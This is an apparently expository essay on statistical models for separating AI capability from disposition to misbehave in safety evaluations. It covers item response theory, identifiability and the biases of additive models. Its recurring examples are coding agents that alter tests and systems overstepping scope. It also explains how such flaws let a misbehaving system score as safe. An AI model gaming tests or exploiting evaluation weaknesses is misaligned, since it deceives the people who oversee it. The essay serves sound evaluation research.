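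That bound on the rate is the same for every system, but the bound on disposition is 0.03/C. If C is 0.95, D must be below about 0.03, but if C is 0.05, D can be anything up to 0.6, so the system might still misbehave in more than half of the cases where it can. At a C of 0.02 the bound is 1.5, and since no probability exceeds 1, the 100 runs place no limit on D. A system with that C that misbehaved whenever it could would still have a 13% chance of not misbehaving in any of the 100 runs.

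The bound on D depends on how many opportunities a system has to misbehave, and 100 runs give these three systems an average of 95, 5 and 2. To lower the bound to 0.1, an evaluator would need 32 safe runs from the system with a C of 0.95, 600 from the one with a C of 0.05, and 1,500 from the one with a C of 0.02. An evaluator who knows only that C is between 0.02 and 0.2 has to use 0.02 to get a cautious bound.

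A zero is therefore stronger evidence of a low disposition when the model was capable of misbehaving. Astra probably had the skill to overstep in OpenAI's scope test, so its zero is evidence of a low disposition, at least in that setting. GPT-5.5's zero in AISI's attack scenarios may mean only that it could not have completed an attack.

### When capability is also unknown

An evaluator usually has to estimate C from the same data as D. Suppose an agent alters the tests in 300 of 10,000 runs of a single scenario, a rate of 3% with very little sampling error. Any C and D whose product is 0.03 fit that rate equally well, including 0.05 and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.05, and 0.03 and 1. On a plot of C against D, these pairs form a curved ridge, and more runs make the ridge narrower but not shorter.

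The product of capability and disposition is identified, but the two factors are not. A parameter is identified if the data could in principle single out one value for it. *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) points out that some models lack identification because they are badly specified, while others would have it if the data were not noisy, missing or aggregated. The ridge of capability and disposition values that fit equally well comes from missing data, and it would disappear if the evaluator could record in which runs the agent was able to cheat.

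Even when C is unknown, a misbehavior rate sets a lower bound on disposition, though not an upper bound. Neither C nor D can be smaller than their product, so a rate of 3% implies that both are at least 0.03. Similarly, if the product model holds and sampling error is small, Astra's 29.2% implies an average D of at least 0.29 in AISI's scenarios, whatever its capability.

The evaluator can tell the pairs apart by adding an equally tempting scenario in which the cheat is much easier, for example with a b_C lower by 3 and a discrimination of 1. The three explanations that all predicted 3% now predict different values.

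| C and D in the original scenario | Original rate | Rate when the act is easier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.6 | 3% | 31% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 3% | 9% |
| 0.6 and 0.05 | 3% | 5% |

Varying the temptation while keeping the act equally hard also separates capability from disposition. If b_D is lowered by 3, the expected misbehavior rate rises from 3% to about 5% for a model with a capability probability of 0.05 and a disposition probability of 0.6, and from 3% to 21% for a model with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. With either method, the evaluator has to know how much one difficulty parameter changed and be confident that the other did not.

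For a given response, the slopes used above are proportional to a_C(1 − C) along θ_C and a_D(1 − D) along θ_D. Every response to one item moves the estimates along the same line on the map, so two items help to separate the traits only if the ratio of these slopes differs between them. The ratio differs most when one item needs only disposition and the other needs only capability. For the weak, inclined agent, a disposition-only item would give a rate near 60% and a capability-only item a rate near 5%. A good test includes both kinds of item and some ordinary scenarios, to check that the rate in those scenarios is about 3%, the product of the other two.

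### What a Bayesian fit reports

Software will often print a disposition score for a weak system anyway. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a distribution of values the researcher considers plausible before seeing any responses, and updates it into a posterior. A common prior for θ_D is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where 0 is the average system. The table shows the posterior after 100 safe runs on an item with discrimination 1 and b_D = 0, for three values of C, assuming the researcher knows C.

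| C | Posterior mean of θ_D | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any runs | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | −3.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | −0.21 | 0.99 |

All three systems behaved identically. The runs support the mean of −3.40, but the weakest system's mean of −0.21 mostly reflects the prior. A reader who sees only the means will conclude that this system has a roughly average disposition and is the most inclined of the three to misbehave. Its standard deviation of 0.99 shows that the runs revealed almost nothing about its disposition, so a ranking that omits standard deviations will mislead.

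Without a prior, maximum likelihood can underestimate disposition. It picks the value of D that makes the observed responses most probable, and for 100 safe runs that value is zero at any C above zero. The estimate of θ_D then goes to minus infinity, so a system looks perfectly safe even if it had only one chance to misbehave.

The problem is worse if the prior correlates the two traits, because evidence about capability then also shifts the estimate of disposition. In Tamano and Mochihashi's updating rule, which approximates beliefs about skills as normal, the estimate of a skill that an item does not test changes only through its prior covariance with the skills that the item does test. If both traits have a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of r, an item that tests only capability changes the estimate of θ_D by r times the change in the estimate of θ_C. Misbehavior scenarios come close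 to this case for a weak system, because they provide information about its capability and almost none about its disposition.

Suppose capability tests put a system's θ_C at −2.94, and there are no responses that bear on its disposition. The fitted θ_D is 1.76 if r is −0.6 and −1.76 if r is +0.6. On an item with a b_D of 0, these give a D of 0.85 and 0.15 respectively. The posterior standard deviation is 0.8 either way, lower than the prior's 1, so the data appear to have narrowed the estimate.

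The value of r usually comes from the other systems in the study, and only the capable ones provide good evidence about both traits. The weak system's disposition score is therefore extrapolated from strong systems, which might be reasonable if the same developer trained all of them in the same way. But if the capable models received different amounts of training against misbehavior, the relationship between the traits in those models may not hold for a model that received none.

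*On Reverse Shrinkage Effects and Shrinkage Overshoot* mentions decision rules for human test-takers that set a separate cutoff for each score on a multidimensional test. If a deployment rule set a cutoff for disposition, a weak AI system could pass or fail on a score that came entirely from r.

### Poirier's model of two hidden decisions

Economists ran into the same problem when they studied hiring. *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model* (Ho, 1982) describes research on whether on-the-job trainees stay with a company after training. A trainee stays only if the employer offers a job and the trainee wants it, but the researcher sees only who stayed. A trainee who left may have lacked an offer, interest in the job, or both.

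In 1980 Dale Poirier proposed a model with a separate equation for each decision. As Poirier (2014), in *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit*, later restated it, there are two binary outcomes, y₁ and y₂, and the researcher observes only their product, z = y₁y₂. The probability of each outcome follows a curve based on the normal distribution, which is very similar in shape to the logistic curve. If the unmeasured influences on the two decisions are uncorrelated, the probability that z is 1 is

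Φ(Xβ₁) × Φ(Xβ₂),

where Φ is the normal curve, X contains measured facts such as the trainee's age, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights on those facts in each decision. This is the noncompensatory model with measured facts in place of latent traits. Poirier's researcher is arguably better off than an AI evaluator, who can't observe θ_C and θ_D.

Ho shows that the model fails if no measured fact affects either decision. Each equation then contains only a constant, and a single observed rate can't determine two constants, which produces the same ridge as before. The model also fails if the two equations have identical weights. According to Stata's documentation for *bivariate probit with partial observability*, the model is particularly difficult to estimate when the same facts go into both equations, and its parameters may not be identified.

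The item response model needs a variable that affects either capability (C) or disposition (D), but not both. For AI misbehavior, this could be a task demand or an incentive. An AI model's size is a poor candidate because it could affect both. *Unreliable Inferences About Unobserved Processes* (Rainey and Jackson, 2017) simulated the case where one explanatory variable influences both hidden outcomes. Small errors in the assumed shape of the curves led to substantial bias, even in large samples. The same errors caused little or no bias when the researcher could observe both outcomes.

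Even when the model is identified, the missing information makes its estimates much less precise. Ho considered a committee of two that approves a proposal only if both members vote yes. The variances of the estimates under Poirier's model were typically tens or hundreds of times as large as when both votes are visible. Offsetting a variance 100 times as large takes about 100 times as much data.

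One of Ho's set-ups is much like an agent that is inclined to misbehave but has low capability. The first member votes yes a little under half the time, and the second almost always does. If the researcher sees only whether the proposal passed, and knows that the unmeasured influences are uncorrelated, the variance of the estimated weight for the second member is 105 times what it would be with both votes visible. If the researcher also sees the first member's vote, the variance is only 2.2 times as large. A no from the first member hides how the second would have voted, just as a lack of capability hides whether the agent would have chosen to misbehave.

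Ho found more generally that the first additional piece of information is usually the most valuable. The loss is also smaller when fewer observations fall into the category that the researcher can't subdivide, but in a trial of a weak AI system, almost every run does.

### What DINA models can tell apart

The DINA model, which treats capability and disposition as present or absent, has an exact answer to the question of which items a test needs. Its parameters are the slip and guess probabilities of each item and the share of test-takers with each profile of traits. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that responses identify all of these if and only if the test meets three conditions:

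- For each trait, at least one item requires that trait alone.
- At least three items require each trait.
- After one single-trait item per trait is set aside, no two traits are required by exactly the same remaining items.

A test of two traits can satisfy the conditions with only five items, for example one that requires capability alone, two that require disposition alone, and two that require both. But a longer test can fail them. Gu and Xu simulated a ten-item test in which one item required only the first trait, one required only the second, and eight required both. This test breaks the last condition because the eight remaining items all require both traits.

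With 100,000 simulated test-takers, two sets of estimates fitted the responses equally well, to the last reported decimal. The guess probabilities of the two single-trait items were 0.199 and 0.201 in one set, and 0.321 and 0.046 in the other. The estimated shares of three of the four profiles also differed slightly. Infinitely many sets fit equally well because the responses supply four equations for five unknowns. Replacing one of the eight joint items with a second single-trait item would satisfy all three conditions.

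The condition about single-trait items matters most for AI evaluation. Suppose a test suite contains pure capability tasks and scenarios where misbehavior requires both traits. Apart from slips and guesses, a system with neither trait and a system with only disposition will both fail the capability tasks and behave safely in the scenarios, so no item in the suite distinguishes them. Even perfect capability tests are therefore not enough to reveal a weak system's disposition. The suite also needs items that require disposition but almost no capability.

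Reversing the scores so that safe behavior counts as 1 does not remove the need for single-trait items. The reversed data follow DINO, the "or" model, and Gu and Xu note that their result carries over to it. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that single-trait items are also necessary under DINA when the researcher has to use the responses to estimate the Q-matrix, which lists the traits each scenario requires.

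A good fit from a one-trait model is only weak evidence that misbehavior depends on a single trait. Junker and Sijtsma (2001) give an example in which models with an "and" rule could detect separate attributes even in data designed to fit the one-trait Rasch model. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no traits, and *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* gives separate identification conditions for its continuous model.

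### Absent, unmeasured or undefined

When a weak system does not misbehave, evaluators may conclude that it has no disposition to do so, that nobody has measured its disposition yet, or that it is too limited to have one. These claims need different evidence and lead to different expectations about what happens when capability improves.

A system lacks the disposition to misbehave if D is close to zero. D describes what the system does when it is able to misbehave, so the evidence has to come from runs in which it was able. If D is close to zero, better tools will have little effect on the rate of misbehavior. With a D of 0.01, raising C from 0.05 to 0.95 raises that rate from 0.05% to 0.95%.

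Disposition is unmeasured when D has a definite value that the responses don't reveal. This is true of the weak, inclined agent after 100 runs. It is able to alter the tests in one run out of 20, and it does so in some definite fraction of those runs. Similarly, Voudouris and colleagues' wine glass is fragile even though nothing has struck it. A test that supplies the missing capability could reveal the agent's D. Until someone runs one, the evaluator should allow for almost any misbehavior rate once C rises.

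Disposition may be undefined if a system can't represent an opportunity to misbehave. If it can never misbehave, C and P are both zero, and dividing P by C to find D gives 0/0. The logistic formula hides this case because σ is never exactly zero, so every system in the data set gets a C above zero and therefore a θ_D, even a program that outputs random characters.

It's debatable how many real AI systems belong in this category. The item response model uses one θ_D for all items, so it assumes that a system's behavior with simple opportunities to misbehave helps predict its behavior with complicated ones. A small language model that copies an answer key left in its prompt may already have a tendency to take shortcuts, which might extend to editing test files once it understands what they are. But a system can be inclined to edit the files only if it has some representation of the act and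 of what it would gain, and the training that provides this representation could also change its tendency to take shortcuts.

An evaluator can decide a particular case by checking whether they can supply the capability without changing the system's weights. If a hint in the prompt is enough to show an agent that it can edit the tests, the agent's disposition was unmeasured, and the evaluator can use the hint to measure it. The hint must not read as permission, because that would also change the incentive. If the system would need further training, any disposition measured afterward belongs to the retrained system, and the original system's safe record is not evidence about that disposition.

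## How additive models mislead when both components are needed

An evaluator who wants separate scores for capability and disposition will probably fit a compensatory model, which adds the two weighted traits inside one logistic function. Tamano and colleagues note that researchers commonly use this model even for tests whose skills don't compensate for each other. They suggest that many people default to it because nobody had made clear how it affects the estimates. The compensatory model is also easier to fit. Wang and Nydick (2014), in *Comparing Two Algorithms for Calibrating the Restricted Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model*, say that noncompensatory models often represent the thinking behind test answers better, but few researchers use them, partly because their item parameters are hard to estimate accurately.

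If misbehavior requires both capability and disposition, the additive model has the wrong functional form. How much this matters depends on which systems the evaluator has tested and what the evaluator wants to know about them.

### Predicting what an upgrade will do

Suppose an evaluator has tested three of the four invented coding agents. The weak, inclined agent altered the tests in 3% of runs, the strong, disinclined agent in 9.5%, and the weak, disinclined agent in 0.5%. The evaluator knows which agents share a level of capability and which share a disposition, and wants to predict how often the weak, inclined agent would alter the tests if an upgrade made it strong.

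The three rates exactly determine the additive model's three unknowns: a baseline, an effect of being strong and an effect of being inclined. Each effect multiplies the odds, so the effect of strength is the ratio between the odds of the two disinclined agents. Those odds are 0.095/0.905, or 0.105, for the strong one and 0.005/0.995, or 0.00503, for the weak one, so strength multiplies the odds by 20.9. The weak, inclined agent has odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.0309. Multiplying these by 20.9 gives predicted odds of 0.646 for the strong, inclined agent, or a probability of 39%.

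The true rate is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Becoming strong multiplies the inclined agent's odds by 42.9, about twice the multiplier for the disinclined agents. The additive model allows only one multiplier for both, and the evaluator had to estimate it from agents that rarely cheat even when they can.

The shortfall is larger for more dangerous systems. If the inclined agent had a D of 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would alter the tests in 4.75% of runs while weak. The additive model would then predict 51% after the upgrade, but the true rate would be 90%.

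The same calculation works for any of the four agents, by leaving it out and predicting its rate from the other three.

| Agent left out | True rate | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and inclined | 3% | 6.0% |
| Strong and disinclined | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| Strong and inclined | 57% | 39% |
| Weak and disinclined | 0.5% | 0.24% |

The additive predictions are too high for the two mismatched agents and too low for the other two, whatever numbers are chosen. Under the product model, the rates of the strong, inclined agent and the weak, disinclined agent always add up to more than the other two rates, and the difference is the gap in C times the gap in D. Whenever this difference is positive, the additive prediction for the strong, inclined agent is too low.

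An evaluator could avoid the error in this example by modeling the logarithm of the rate instead of the logarithm of the odds. Under the product model, log P = log C + log D, so the effects add up on that scale. The prediction becomes 0.03 × 0.095/0.005, which is exactly 57%. With noisy data, however, such a regression can predict a probability above 1, which a logistic curve never does.

If the evaluator tests all four agents the same number of times, the additive model's best fit gives rates of 3.2%, 9.7%, 56.8% and 0.3%, all within a quarter of a percentage point of the true rates. The evaluator would need about 4,400 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the misfit at the 5% significance level. An additive model can therefore fit almost perfectly when the study includes strong, inclined agents, yet be badly wrong about such agents when the study leaves them out.

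### Correcting for capability without limit

Evaluators may also want to adjust a misbehavior rate for capability. If two systems misbehave equally often and one is more skilled, the skilled one has passed up more opportunities to misbehave, so its disposition should be lower. The additive model makes this adjustment, but keeps making it even after extra skill stops creating new opportunities.

The table shows the disposition each model implies for a system that misbehaves in 10% of runs. All discriminations are 1 and all difficulties are 0.

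| θ_C | C | D under the product | θ_D under the product | θ_D under the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 1.65 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.105 | −2.14 | −5.14 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.101 | −2.19 | −7.20 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.100 | −2.20 | −9.20 |

The two models put their zero points in different places, so the estimates are best compared within each column. As θ_C rises from 2.94 to 7, the estimate of θ_D falls by 0.06 under the product model and by 4.06 under the additive model. A fall of 4.06 divides the odds by about 58. But a system with a C of 0.95 can already misbehave in almost every run. Raising C to 0.999 gives it only about five more opportunities per hundred runs, and holding back in those runs would add only a little to the restraint it has already shown.

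For a fixed misbehavior rate, each small rise in θ_C should lower the estimate of θ_D by (1 − C)/(1 − D) times as much. The additive model always uses a ratio of 1, which is about right when C and D are both small, because odds and probabilities are then nearly the same. When C is close to 1, the correct ratio is close to zero. For a weak system with a high D, the additive correction is too small. For example, if C is 0.12 and D is 0.84, the correct ratio is about 5.5.

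A developer could therefore improve a model's disposition score without improving its behavior. If a new version is more skilled than the old one but misbehaves at the same rate on the same scenarios, the additive model gives it a lower θ_D. If the old version was already capable of misbehaving in nearly every run, this drop is almost entirely an artifact of the formula. To find out whether the new version is less inclined to misbehave, the evaluator would need harder scenarios, where the extra skill creates opportunities the old version did not have.

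### A false trend with scale

Suppose a developer releases five models of increasing size and capability, all with a D of 0.3. Their misbehavior rate rises from 0.5% for the smallest to 29.5% for the largest. A plot of these rates against size would suggest that the larger models are more disposed to misbehave, although all five misbehave in 30% of the cases where they are able to.

A common remedy is to add a measure of capability as a covariate to a logistic regression and look at the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. The table shows the result when the evaluator knows each model's θ_C exactly and runs every model the same large number of times.

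| θ_C | C | True rate | Rate predicted from θ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| −2 | 0.12 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 26.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 29.5% | 35.4% |

The smallest model misbehaves about 80% less often than the regression predicts, the middle model about 40% more often, and the largest about 17% less often. An evaluator who attributes these gaps to disposition will conclude that disposition gets worse from the smallest model to the middle one and then improves in the largest, and more runs would only make this pattern look more certain.

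The regression fails because it uses a single slope for capability. Under the product model, the log-odds of misbehavior rise with θ_C at a rate of (1 − C)/(1 − C × D). In this family the slope is 0.99 for the smallest model, 0.59 for the middle one and 0.03 for the largest. The regression's fitted slope is 0.38, which is too shallow for the small models and too steep for the large ones.

Adding a curved term for capability would help within this family, but the slope also depends on D. When C is 0.95, the slope is 0.06 for a system with a D of 0.1 and 0.34 for one with a D of 0.9. A curve that fits one developer's models could therefore be wrong for another's. If every system in a comparison has a C close to 1 on the scenarios used, it would be better to leave capability out of the regression, because the raw rates are close to D.

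### Small differences on average

Psychologists have compared additive and product models since the 1980s, and several found that the choice made little difference. Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, started with a 20-item test that followed the additive model. For each item, they chose the product-model parameters that most closely reproduced its response probabilities across 2,000 simulated people, and they repeated this for trait correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

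The two versions of the test produced nearly the same distribution of total scores. The share of people with any given score never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points. The largest differences were at the top, where the product model produced fewer high scores. To detect the difference reliably, a researcher would need at least 1,678 scores from each model if the traits were uncorrelated, and 15,311 if they correlated at 0.75. (These figures are for a 95% chance of detection at a significance level of 1%.)

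Single responses were almost as hard to tell apart. Spray and colleagues imagined an ideal observer who knows both people's traits and all the item parameters. The observer sees two responses to an item, one from each model, and must say which model produced which. Guessing would succeed half the time. The observer's highest success rate on any item was 55.5% when the traits were uncorrelated and no more than 52% when their correlation was 0.75.

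The responses did contain some evidence about which model was right. Spray and colleagues also fitted a formula with a parameter μ that is 1 for the product model and 0 for the additive one. With 2,000 simulated people, the estimates of μ were statistically close to the correct value for both kinds of data, although the errors grew as the correlation between the traits rose. Spray and colleagues still concluded that the two models would be difficult to distinguish without prior knowledge of the item parameters or the traits. An AI evaluator is also unlikely to have anywhere near 2,000 different systems to test.

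*Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* supports the same conclusion with data simulated from the product model. The additive model estimated the traits about as well as the correct model did, and it also estimated their correlation well. Tamano and colleagues add that the two models' errors were especially similar when the traits were highly correlated.

Where the remaining differences occur matters more for AI safety than their average size. Ackerman (1987), in *A Comparison Study of the Unidimensional IRT Estimation*, matched 40 pairs of items in much the same way. He found that the probabilities differed little, and mostly at combinations of trait levels that very few people would have. In the study by Spray and colleagues, expected total scores differed most when either trait was low.

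One of the items that Spray and colleagues published gives a sense of the size of these differences. It depends about equally on both traits, and about 42% of people answer it correctly under either model. Putting different trait values into the two formulas gives these probabilities:

| Traits | Additive model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| Both average (0 and 0) | 39% | 48% |
| Both high (2 and 2) | 97% | 94% |
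| Mismatched (−2 and 2) | 40% | 14% |
| Very mismatched (−3 and 3) | 40% | 4% |

The matching procedure minimized error across the whole simulated population, so it allowed a large error for a rare kind of person. How rare such people are depends on the correlation between the traits. Suppose both traits are normally distributed, and call someone mismatched if they are at least one standard deviation above average on one trait and at least one below on the other. If the traits are uncorrelated, 5% of people are mismatched. The share falls to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and rises to 12.5% at −0.5.

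School skills are usually positively correlated, so education studies have good reason to concentrate on zero and positive correlations, but capability and disposition may well be negatively correlated. Spray and colleagues noted that the two versions of their test might differ significantly in how much information they provide about negatively correlated traits, though they did not simulate this case.

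Ackerman also fitted one-trait models to his simulated responses, as an evaluator might when using a single scale of misbehavior. When the two traits were uncorrelated, the single score correlated at only about 0.59 with each of them. In the data from the product model, the single estimate of an item's difficulty correlated at 0.99 with one of the item's two difficulties but at only about 0.4 with the other. Ackerman thought a narrow range of values for the second difficulty might partly explain this. If the same thing happened with misbehavior scenarios, a scale that appeared to rank them by how strongly they tempt a system could mostly be ranking them by how hard the act is.

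### Large errors for mismatched systems

Buchholz and Hartig (2018), in *The impact of ignoring the partially compensatory relation between ability dimensions*, examined mismatched test-takers. In two simulation studies, they generated responses from a noncompensatory model and scored them with a compensatory (additive) one, varying the correlation between the abilities, which items required each ability, and the distribution of abilities among the test-takers. Using the wrong model had negligible effects when abilities were normally distributed. With a uniform distribution, which includes many more mismatched people, the additive model greatly underestimated a person's high ability if their other ability was low.

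A collection of AI systems may resemble the uniform case more than the normal one. Evaluators choose systems rather than sampling them at random, often to cover a wide range from small open models to the newest commercial ones. They may also include models deliberately trained to misbehave. Such a study could contain many mismatched systems even if such systems are rare among all those in use.

Tamano and colleagues worked out why the underestimation occurs. They considered the point on the map where a person's true skills lie and asked in which direction the additive model would move the estimate from there. In the notation used for misbehavior, the expected push on the disposition estimate is

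Σ a_D (P_product − P_additive) − θ_D,

where the sum runs over all the items and a_D is each item's discrimination in the additive model. The last term comes from the prior, which pulls every estimate toward the average. The term in parentheses is the difference between how often the system really misbehaves on an item and how often the additive model predicts that it will.

For a system with low capability and high disposition, this difference is negative on most items that need both traits. The additive formula predicts frequent misbehavior because high disposition offsets low capability in the sum. The system misbehaves less often than that because it lacks the capability, so fitting lowers its trait estimates until the predictions match the responses. On the item from Spray and colleagues, a system at −2 on capability and 2 on disposition has a predicted rate of 40% and a true rate of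 14%. Each such item pushes the estimate down by about 0.26 times the item's discrimination.

This push mostly affects the disposition estimate because of how the additive model fits items with unequal difficulties. In scenarios where the act is easy but the temptation is weak, disposition mostly determines which average systems misbehave, so the additive model gives these items a high discrimination on disposition and a low one on capability. When a very weak system doesn't misbehave in these scenarios, the model lowers the system's estimated disposition more than its estimated capability.

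To check this account, Tamano and colleagues simulated a million learners with uncorrelated, normally distributed skills answering 120 problems, 100 requiring both skills and 20 requiring only one. The calculated push correlated at about 0.9 with the actual error. Among learners in the bottom quarter on the first skill and the top quarter on the second, the additive model underestimated the second skill by 0.44 standard deviations on average. For learners with the reverse profile, it underestimated the first skill by 0.39. The lower skill was off by no more than 0.02 in either group. Based on the calculated push, the lower skill should have been somewhat underestimated too. Tamano and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the calculation using only the slope at the starting point.

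An error of 0.44 is moderate. If a weak system has a true θ_D of 1.5, underestimating it by 0.44 would lower D on an item of average difficulty from 0.82 to 0.74. But 0.44 is an average for everyone in the two outer quarters, including many people who are only slightly mismatched, and the error is probably larger for extreme cases. It also makes an incapable but strongly inclined system look safer than it is. For a capable but disinclined system, the main error is that the additive model underestimates capability.

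Skill estimates were slightly too high, by 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations, for learners close to the average on both skills. For these learners, the product model gives a higher probability of success than the additive model, as in the first row of the table for the item from Spray and colleagues. The overestimates were larger, about 0.17 standard deviations, for learners in the bottom quarter on both skills, partly because the prior pulls estimates toward the average.

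An evaluator who fits the wrong model will see almost no sign of it in the standard errors of the item parameters. Statisticians use one formula for the variance of an estimate when the model is right and another when it may be wrong. When Tamano and colleagues compared the two for tests of two and three skills, the results differed on average by 0.3% to 0.4% for the difficulties and by 1.3% to 1.5% for the discriminations.

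The additive model can overstate how precisely traits are estimated. The weak, inclined coding agent has a misbehavior rate of 3%. Under the additive model with a discrimination of 1, each response provides 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029, units of information about its disposition, compared with 0.00495 under the product model. The additive formula therefore gives about 137 runs for a standard error of 0.5, when 808 are needed. An evaluator who stopped at 137 would report a standard error of 0.5 when the correct value is about 1.2.

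The bias may also affect evaluators who track a system across versions. Tamano and Mochihashi simulated learners whose skills changed over time and tracked them with both kinds of model. The additive model significantly underestimated the skills, while the noncompensatory model recovered them accurately. If a developer repeatedly tested an AI system during training, the additive estimate of its disposition could be too low early on, when its capability was still low. The estimate might then rise as the system became more capable, even if the system's disposition stayed the same.

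### When misbehavior lowers the disposition score

Additive models can also produce scores that change in the wrong direction. Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman (2009), in *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, showed that a correct answer can lower a student's estimated ability on one of a test's dimensions. They proved that maximum likelihood estimates are guaranteed to produce such results in additive models. They questioned whether anyone should use multidimensional models to score high-stakes tests.

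The equivalent for an AI system is an extra act of misbehavior that lowers its disposition score. Suppose an evaluator uses two kinds of scenario and fits an additive model in which every difficulty is 0. In simple scenarios, capability and disposition both have a discrimination of 1, so the log-odds of misbehavior are θ_C + θ_D. In technical scenarios, capability has a discrimination of 2, so the log-odds are 2θ_C + θ_D. Subtracting the simple log-odds from the technical log-odds gives θ_C. Disposition, θ_D, is then twice the simple log-odds minus the technical log-odds.

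If the system misbehaves in 50 out of 100 runs of each kind, both log-odds are 0 and so are both traits. If it instead misbehaves in 60 of the technical runs, the log-odds for those runs rise to 0.41, which raises θ_C to 0.41 and lowers θ_D to −0.41. The system's disposition score improves even though it misbehaved in ten more runs and its results in the other runs did not change.

The reasoning behind this is partly sound. Misbehavior in a technical scenario is evidence of skill, and a skilled system that behaves safely in half of the simple scenarios must have chosen to. The product model can produce the same kind of reversal for the same reason. Hooker and colleagues found paradoxical results with many response models and estimation methods.

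But the product model limits this, because the disposition component, D, cannot be lower than the observed rate of misbehavior, apart from sampling error. If the system misbehaved in 90 of the technical runs, its D in those scenarios would be at least about 0.9. The additive model would give it a θ_D of −2.20, the same as the strong, disinclined agent in the earlier example, whose D is 0.1. If the evaluator's release rule set a maximum disposition score, the system could pass because it had misbehaved more often.

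Evaluators could catch many of these cases by changing one response from safe to unsafe, refitting the model, and checking whether any system's disposition score improves. A small improvement may be a legitimate inference about capability, but one large enough to reverse a decision is a reason not to base that decision on the score alone.

### Whether a good average fit is enough

The additive model may still be a reasonable choice because it has fewer parameters per item and predicts total scores almost as well as the product model in the populations simulated by Ackerman and by Spray and colleagues. With the small data sets typical of AI evaluation, a simple model with some bias may produce better estimates than a correct model with large sampling errors.

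How convincing this is depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The additive model is probably good enough for predicting how often the tested systems, or similar ones, will misbehave on similar scenarios. It fitted all four coding agents to within a quarter of a percentage point. It could also serve as a quick first analysis of a large set of scenarios, to find any with unusual results.

An additive model is much less suitable for predicting what a system will do after an upgrade. The evaluator may have no data on the upgraded system's combination of capability and disposition, so the prediction depends largely on the shape of the formula. Averages over the tested systems also give little weight to errors on mismatched systems, which are high in one component and low in the other, but those errors matter a great deal in safety work. A weak system that is inclined to misbehave could become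 dangerous if someone gave it better tools. Most developers presumably hope to release a capable system with little inclination to misbehave, and its safety depends on that inclination staying low.

Tamano and colleagues make a similar point about students. When two skills are highly correlated, fewer students are strong in one and weak in the other, but the additive model still underestimates the stronger skill of those who are. In an entrance examination, that error could keep a student from being admitted. An AI release decision likewise concerns one system, and a low average error across other systems doesn't make the estimate for that system more accurate.

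The product model could also mislead if the traits actually compensate for each other. Tamano and colleagues expect that it would then reverse the additive model's errors and overestimate the lower trait of mismatched test-takers, though they had not tested this. Such an error would overestimate the disposition of a strong, disinclined system, which would be a false alarm, or the capability of a weak, inclined one.

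An evaluator who can't decide between the models can fit both and compare their forecasts for the upgrade. For the coding agent, the forecasts would be 39% and 57%, and either is high enough to justify withholding the upgrade. If only one forecast were acceptable, the evaluator would need to test the agent with the missing capability supplied, because the existing responses might fit both models equally well.

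## Item response and regression models already fitted to AI safety data

Four studies from 2026 fitted item response models or logistic regressions to real AI safety data, and none used a noncompensatory model. In three of them, AI models mostly received harmful requests and scored 1 for a safe answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight benchmarks, some of which test truthfulness or needless refusals instead. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HarmBench, one of those eight. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same requests in ten languages. The fourth study, AISI's *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), put AI models in simulated workplaces where they had chances to act against the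 wishes of the people they worked for.

| Study | Data | Statistical model | Information about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 AI models, 5,067 usable items | One trait per benchmark, then factor analysis | None |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 AI models, 398 items | Additive, with up to ten traits; the preferred version has three traits and one trait per item | None |
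| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 AI models, 1.9 million responses | One safety trait plus terms for language and prompt | A check for failures to understand, in one model family |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | 23 AI models, 628,653 runs | Logistic regression on 12 features of the situation | Four groups ranked by general capability |

### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored a response as 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards. This is usually a refusal, but on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful, it is an answer. They fitted the one-trait logistic model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models that had a valid score for every item.

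One factor explained 47% of the variance in trait estimates across the AI models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard are at opposite ends of refusal strictness because AI models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging all eight benchmarks therefore partly cancels out the differences between models in refusal strictness.

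The item estimates were unstable until the researchers added priors. They had thousands of items and fewer than 200 test-takers, the reverse of a normal exam. If an item separates the AI models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits it better, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit. The researchers split the AI models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and re-estimated them in the other. Without priors, those items kept 38% of their discrimination on HarmBench and 28% on another benchmark, AdvBench. Priors on the discriminations and intercepts raised these figures to 76% and 68%. The noncompensatory model has four parameters per item instead of two, so it would probably need stronger priors or more AI models.

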